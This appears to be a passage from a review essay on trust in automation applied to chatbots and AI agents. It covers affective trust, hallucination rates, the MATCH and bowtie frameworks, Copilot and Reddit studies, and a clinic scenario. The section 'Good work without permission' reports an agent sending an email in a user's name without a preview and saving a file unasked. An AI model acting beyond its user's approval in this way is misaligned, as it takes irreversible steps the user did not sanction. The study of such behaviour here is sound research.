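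A general good impression could produce the same result without affective trust causing anything. Suppose that users' overall impression of an aid influences all their answers. It correlates at 0.7 with their ratings of the aid's usefulness, 0.9 with their affective trust and 0.7 with their intention to rely on it, and nothing else connects the three. Usefulness and intention will then correlate at 0.49. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship passes through a third factor, about 0.34 of this, or roughly 70%, will appear to pass through affective trust. Affective trust appears to link judgement and reliance only because its questions measure the overall impression best.

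This is plausible because questions about warmth are likely to capture liking. Shang and colleagues had to remove some word pairs from their scale, including "unpleasant" and "likable". They also say that pairs such as "rude" and "cordial" measure likability, which they consider part of affective trust. Their scale therefore can't show whether affective trust has any effect beyond liking. They showed that affective trust differs from moral trust, but didn't compare it with a separate measure of how much people liked the chatbot.

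Evidence from trust between people suggests that cognitive and affective trust are distinct, rather than both reflecting a single good impression. In McAllister's data, the two were related differently to what supervisors and colleagues reported. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (2024) found that high cognitive trust could mostly make up for a lack of affective trust when people decided whether to rely on someone, but not when they decided whether to disclose something to that person. An overall good impression should have affected both decisions in much the same way.

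If the same is true of chatbots, a user might follow the advice of a cold but accurate tax program, yet tell only a warm one about debts she has hidden from her family. Researchers who measure only reliance would then miss the main effect of affective trust. A friendly manner would endanger users more by leading them to give away private information than by leading them to accept wrong answers. So far this is a prediction from research on people, and Shang and colleagues' incompetent but warm chatbot is a reason to worry about wrong answers too.

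There is fairly good evidence that people distinguish competence from care, but only weak evidence that affective trust separately causes reliance on AI. Most of the evidence on reliance comes from studies in which each participant answered several questions in one sitting, and the experiments that changed a chatbot's warmth didn't measure whether participants followed its advice.

An experiment could separate care from liking by giving people one of two equally accurate chatbots. One would be funny and charming but ignore what users told it about themselves. The other would be dull but would remember, for example, that a user had a bad knee and adjust its exercise advice. Researchers would ask people how much they liked the chatbot and whether it seemed to care about them. They would also count how often people switched to the chatbot's answer after disagreeing with it, as Holland and colleagues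 did. If people liked the charming chatbot more but switched to the considerate one's answers more often, liking couldn't explain the difference in switching.

McAllister also predicted that strong affective trust would become independent of the cognitive trust it grew from, because people who are convinced that someone cares about them explain away that person's failures. A single session can't test this. De Visser and colleagues found that people lost trust in humanlike agents more slowly, which is compatible with the prediction, but their participants had no long relationship with the agent. Ng and Zhang call for studies that follow chatbot users over time. Such a study could compare new users with people who have confided in the same chatbot for a year, to see which group is slower to notice when its answers get worse.

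## How well the models describe trust in language models and AI agents

Muir's operators supervised a pump with one job, and they could soon tell from the level in the vat whether the pump was doing it. A language model may draft a letter, explain a tax rule and write a program within an hour, and its user often can't tell whether the results are right. Researchers have applied the older models of trust to such systems and developed new trust models for them.

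### What generative AI changes

Lee and See thought people should judge each function of a machine separately. A driver can do this because each of her car's functions has its own name and switch. A chatbot has one text box for everything, so its user has to work out what its separate functions are. Even "summarizing" may be too broad to judge as one function, if the chatbot does well with one-page letters and badly with long ones full of test results.

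A language model's reliability also varies from one question to the next. In the plant experiments, a pump kept the same kind of fault for a whole run, so operators had time to learn how far they could trust it. But a chatbot user who gets twenty good answers about grammar learns little about how well the chatbot will answer a question on drug doses.

A chatbot user may not notice when the chatbot fails. An invented court case looks like a real one, and a summary that omits a fact still seems complete. Gao and Lee's equations allow for operators who can't see how well a machine is performing because they have switched it off. Those operators get no new information, but a chatbot user who believes a wrong answer gets misleading information, so her trust may grow when it should shrink.

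The system can also change while its brand name stays the same. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, compares OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with its predecessor in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The new version scored 2 points higher overall but 14 points lower on a test of questions about code, because it omitted key facts more often. Someone who had learned from experience to trust the old version with such questions would now trust the new one too much.

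AI agents act as well as advise. The pump also acted, but it could only change a flow rate. An agent with access to someone's email and files can do many things, some of which other people will see. A person can ignore bad advice, but she can't take back an email that an agent has already sent in her name. Researchers usually measure reliance on decision aids by how often people switch to the aid's answer, but that doesn't work here because there is no answer to switch to.

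### Ability without candour

An AI system can answer many questions correctly and still often give wrong answers when it could decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its scores include the share of questions that a model answers correctly and the "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

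In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers. But Artificial Analysis reports that it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two assistants each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one has the first hallucination rate and the other has the second. The first assistant gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2. Wrong answers therefore make up 29% of the answers users receive from the first assistant and 3% of those from the second, even though both have the same accuracy over the 100 questions.

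Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that reward correct answers and don't penalize wrong ones. The rate of guessing can change quickly. On an earlier set of questions, it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The questions are hard, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model will make things up when it summarizes a letter.

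The older models have no obvious place for whether a system guesses or admits that it doesn't have an answer. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, guessing could be a lack of integrity, if the user thinks an adviser ought to admit ignorance, or a lack of ability, if the system can't identify which of its answers are reliable. Lee and See would probably classify it under process. A user who never checks the answers has no reason to lower her rating of the system's integrity, ability or process.

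### Two frameworks for AI

In Q. Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar's MATCH model, from *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, users can't see a system's ability, benevolence and integrity, so they infer them from cues, as in Schlicker and colleagues' later model. These cues come from the content the AI generates, from features meant to make the system transparent, such as accuracy figures and explanations, and from the way people interact with the system, including its visual design.

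A user can judge a cue by examining it carefully or by applying a rule of thumb, such as that machines are more accurate than people or that a system must be competent if it explains itself. People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation to examine the cue carefully. Liao and Sundar imagine a symptom checker used by both patients and their doctors. A doctor can compare the suggested diagnosis with the symptoms. A patient may have little besides an official-looking certificate on which to base a judgment.

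Rules of thumb can be useful. The certificate, for example, is a good guide if an independent body awards it only after testing the system. Liao and Sundar therefore recommend cues that are truthful, relevant to the system's qualities, and likely to lead the intended users to an accurate judgement. They also favour cues that take money or effort to produce, because these are harder for a dishonest maker to fake.

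MATCH dates from 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and some of its categories are hard to tell apart when applied to language models. A chatbot's explanation is itself generated content, so it isn't an independent check on the answer. Liao and Sundar ranked an easily understood explanation as harder to provide than an accuracy figure. The order is probably reversed for a language model, since it can write a convincing explanation with almost no effort, but measuring its accuracy takes a test. MATCH also covers trust only as an attitude and leaves out reliance.

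In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) object that earlier models cover mostly one side of the relationship. One side of their "bowtie" model is the user, including her demographics, ideology, background and perceptions. The other side is the system, including the technology, the product, the experts who worked on it and the organizations behind it. The knot in the middle stands for the relationships between and within the two sides, and researchers have to discover these for each case.

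In one study, 29 people rated the accuracy of two charts from a tool that uses ChatGPT to analyse Greek political speeches, on a scale from 1 to 5. One group believed that ChatGPT had produced both charts, and rated the second 0.64 points higher than the first. The other group believed that people had checked the second chart, and rated it 1.00 point higher than the first. The claim that people had checked the chart therefore accounts for at most about a third of a point.

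Paraschou and colleagues also conclude that a lack of transparency reduces trust, because ratings fell when participants could no longer read the speeches behind the charts. However, without seeing either speech, participants rated a chart of the governing party leader's speech 3.76 and one of the opposition leader's 3.17. Several doubted that an opposition leader would sound as neutral as the second chart suggested. They seem to have judged the charts partly by what they already believed about the politicians.

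The interviews provide better support for including the people behind a system. Participants worried that the data journalists involved might be politically biased, but they did not worry about this with the political scientists. The correlations are much less certain. For example, people who were more engaged in politics tended to think the tool was more competent (a correlation of 0.47), but with 29 participants the true correlation could be from about 0.13 to 0.71, and the researchers examined many such pairs of variables.

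The bowtie model, like Hoff and Bashir's layers, is a list of factors to investigate. It doesn't predict how strongly any factor will affect trust, or in which direction.

### What users learn from experience

Programmers are a good group for studying how trust changes with use because they can test much of what an AI system gives them. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, which writes code and answers questions about it. About half had never used Copilot. The students answered the same six questions before and after a lecture that explained how Copilot works and showed some of its mistakes, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

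After the lecture, 49.3% of students said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. After the project, the figures were 39.4% and 36.6%. Many students had changed their minds, but in opposite directions, and average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 at the start to 3.08 after the lecture and 3.15 at the end.

The largest change by far was in whether students felt they understood Copilot well enough to predict what it would do next. Agreement rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture and then to 3.83. Lee and See would expect this to raise trust, yet overall trust rose very little. Perhaps this is because the students also learned where Copilot fails, and so trusted it more for some tasks and less for others. The survey questions were about Copilot as a whole, so they couldn't detect this.

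Students also drew different conclusions from similar experiences. After the project, 54% of those whose trust had fallen said that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do part of the work, but so did 29% of those whose trust had risen. Incorrect code came up in 26% of the explanations from students whose trust rose after the lecture. A model in which errors simply reduce trust can't explain these results. An account based on expectations explains them better, and 29% of the students whose trust didn't change during the project said that Copilot had performed as they expected.

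Shah and colleagues interpret their results with MATCH, and the students' reasons fit its categories well. For example, correct code is a cue in the generated content, and learning how Copilot produces code is a form of transparency. But MATCH would have fitted equally well if trust had fallen. The study also had no comparison group without the lecture, and its survey didn't measure how much the students relied on Copilot. Nearly a third of those who lost trust during the project said Copilot couldn't find the right place in the code, which may be less of a problem with assistants newer than the spring 2025 version they used.

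*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger and less controlled set of data, 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators labelled a sample, and the researchers used language models to label the rest. They classed 31% of the posts as trust, 26% as distrust, 41% as neither and 1% as both. Personal experience was by far the most common reason for either attitude.

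About 95% of the posts that expressed trust mentioned the AI's competence, while 29% mentioned benevolence and 11% integrity. The three qualities rank in the same order in Yu's pooled correlations. But benevolence and integrity are hard to recognize in a short post. At least one annotator saw integrity in 580 of the sampled posts, but a majority saw it in only 58. The language models also had difficulty recognizing these two qualities. On an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, GPT-5 mini scored 0.97 for competence, 0.41 for benevolence and 0.20 for integrity.

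It's also doubtful whether all of these posts are about trust. In one "trust" post, a student is pleased that ChatGPT made a physics cheat sheet. This shows that the student found it useful, which adoption models treat as a belief separate from trust. In a "distrust" post, a user complains that GPT-4 suddenly stopped following simple prompts that had always worked. That user had GPT-4's past good performance to go on, but it no longer seemed to apply.

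Probably more than 1% of the posts express both trust and distrust, because the language model that labelled them found only 15% of the test-set posts that annotators had labelled as both. Pessianzadeh and colleagues treat trust and distrust as distinct attitudes, but their method is poor at finding people who have both.

### Good work without permission

Trust in an agent may depend on whether it asks before acting, as well as on the quality of its work. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the task was, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

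| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this as a risk. Pochampally and colleagues call the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret", meaning that a user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without her approval. They suggest that, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, the quality of the output concerns ability, while respect for the limits of the user's permission concerns integrity.

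The students' lower trust may partly reflect the quality of the email, which they thought was the least successful piece of work. It is also unclear whether the agent went beyond its instructions, since the task was to write and send the message. One student admitted telling it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text.

The schedule task is a better comparison. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without being asked, but average trust was still 3.85. An unexpected action may therefore do little damage to trust if it is harmless and stays on the user's computer. The submission check had the highest stakes, yet the students seldom wanted the agent to ask first, presumably because it only gave advice and left the submitting to them.

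Trust was about 0.8 points lower for the email than for the other tasks, but the wish for approval was about 2 points higher. This supports treating trust, which is an attitude, as separate from the willingness to be vulnerable. A student may think the agent writes good emails and still want to read each one before it goes to a professor. The ratings also differed between tasks within a single session, so the students' trust showed some of what Lee and See call functional specificity.

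Researchers could test whether permission matters apart from quality by sending either a good or a poor email on each student's behalf and letting only some students in each group see it first. If skipping the preview reduced trust as much for the good email as for the poor one, poor quality couldn't explain the effect.

### An omitted allergy

Another way to compare the models is to apply them all to one case. Suppose a clinic clerk has used an AI assistant for three months to summarize referral letters for the doctors, and the summaries have been good. Then a nurse notices that a summary left out a penicillin allergy mentioned in the letter. The patient is not harmed, but the clerk hears about the error. The next morning she has thirty new letters. She can summarize them by hand, use the assistant as before, or use it and check its summaries against the letters.

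Muir's theory predicts that the clerk will trust the assistant less, even though nobody was harmed, because the omission is a sign of incompetence. It also predicts that she will then use the assistant less and check it more. It would count against the theory if she blamed the assistant for the omission but trusted it as much as before, or if she trusted it less but didn't change how she worked.

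According to Lee and Moray, people tend to stop using automation when they trust it less than their own ability to do the task. A clerk who finds medical letters hard to summarize may therefore keep using an AI assistant even after her trust in it falls. A colleague who has summarized letters by hand for years would be more likely to stop. The rule would be wrong if clerks with equal trust in the assistant were equally likely to stop, however confident they were in their own summaries. It covers only the choice between automatic and manual work, whereas the clerk's most sensible option may be to keep using the assistant and check its summaries.

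Mayer, Davis and Schoorman would expect her to think less of the assistant's ability. Her view of its benevolence and integrity should change only if she has reason to doubt them, such as learning that the supplier knew about the omissions and kept quiet. The allergy has also reminded her how harmful a mistake can be, so she may stop giving the assistant letters that list medicines but continue with routine ones. It would count against the model if she lowered all three ratings equally with no hint of bad faith, or if she took the same risks as before despite trusting the assistant less and seeing more danger.

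Adoption models predict that she will keep using the assistant unless the doctors now disapprove of it, because one omission in hundreds of letters hardly changes how useful it is. They don't predict whether she will check its letters. Her case would count against these models if she stopped using the assistant even though she still found it useful, easy to use and trustworthy, and her colleagues still approved.

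In Lee and See's model, how much trust a clerk loses when an assistant leaves an allergy out of a summary depends on what she knew beforehand. If she trusted the assistant only because its earlier summaries had been good, the error removes her only reason to trust it. If she also knew that it shortens a letter by selecting what seems important, she can see why it might drop a detail mentioned once. She could then look up allergies herself and still trust the rest of the summary. It would count against this account if clerks who understood the process lost as much trust as clerks who didn't understand it but had trusted the assistant equally at first.

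The perfect automation schema predicts that a clinic clerk will lose more trust in an assistant that leaves something out if she thought of it as a kind of calculator than if she knew that language models leave things out. This prediction would be wrong if people who expected perfection lost no more trust than people who expected mistakes. Hoff and Bashir would also consider her circumstances the next morning, including her workload and whether the clinic lets her choose whether to use the assistant. If trust affected use just as strongly among clerks required to use the assistant as among those free to stop, that would contradict their account of when trust matters.

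When a clerk finds that a program has left something out of its summary of a letter, her cognitive trust in it should fall, but her affective trust may survive. She probably has little affective trust in a program that only summarizes letters. She might have some if it also chats with her in a friendly way, and she would then be slower to stop using it. This prediction would be wrong if clerks with strong affective trust stopped using the program as quickly as clerks without such trust, given equal cognitive trust at the start.

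In MATCH, the nurse's discovery is a new cue. A clerk with enough time and medical knowledge might compare twenty old summaries with the letters and adjust her trust to what she finds. A clerk with neither would rely on a rule of thumb. If an irrelevant cue, such as a neater layout, swayed both clerks equally, that would be evidence against MATCH. The bowtie model emphasizes the clerk's background and her opinion of the people behind the assistant. A note that a nurse had checked each summary should therefore raise her trust. If such notes made no difference, that would count against the model's emphasis on people.

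| Model | Trust the next day | Use the next day | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | Lower | Less use, more checking | Good that visible faults reduce trust, weak that use follows trust |
| Lee and Moray | Lower, with part of the fall still to come | Unchanged unless trust drops below self-confidence | Moderate, as a tendency with exceptions |
| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Lower because of ability alone | Fewer risky letters | Good between people at work, weak for AI |
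| Adoption models | Almost unchanged | Continues | Good for intentions, moderate for adoption, very weak for accepting particular answers |
| Lee and See | Much lower if based on results alone, otherwise lower mainly for details such as allergies | Continues with checks on allergies if she understands the process | Fair for the separate bases, little for which trust is fragile |
| Perfect automation schema | Much lower if she expected perfection | Less use than after a colleague's mistake | Mixed |
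| Hoff and Bashir | Lower, by an unspecified amount | Depends on workload and freedom to choose | Good as a list of influences, weak as a prediction |
| Cognitive and affective trust | Cognitive lower, affective nearly unchanged | Continues longer if affective trust is strong | Fair for the distinction, weak for its effect on use |
| MATCH | Depends on whether she can examine the evidence | No prediction | Mostly indirect, from research on websites and AI explanations |
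| Bowtie model | Depends on her background and view of the makers | No prediction | Weak, from one study of 29 people |

Nearly all the models predict that trust falls, so asking clerks how much they trust the assistant would do little to show which model is most accurate. The models differ more in their predictions about use. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies. In one, which deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. Lee and Moray's rule explains this more easily than Muir's theory does, because someone can lose trust in a system and still trust it more than she trusts herself. But habit could produce the same result.

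Studies that each apply a single model can't show which model predicts best. Paraschou and colleagues describe one study that used McKnight's model to examine how expressions of uncertainty affect trust in language models, and another that used MATCH to examine how online communities influence developers' trust. The two studies covered different questions and different systems. A clinic could compare the models more fairly by measuring the same clerks' self-confidence, expectations and understanding of the assistant before any omission came to light, and recording which summaries they checked afterwards.

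These predictions all depend on somebody noticing the missing allergy. If the assistant omits something important from one summary in 200, a clerk who carefully checks 100 summaries has about a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong. Models in which trust follows experience would then predict that she trusts the assistant more and checks it less.
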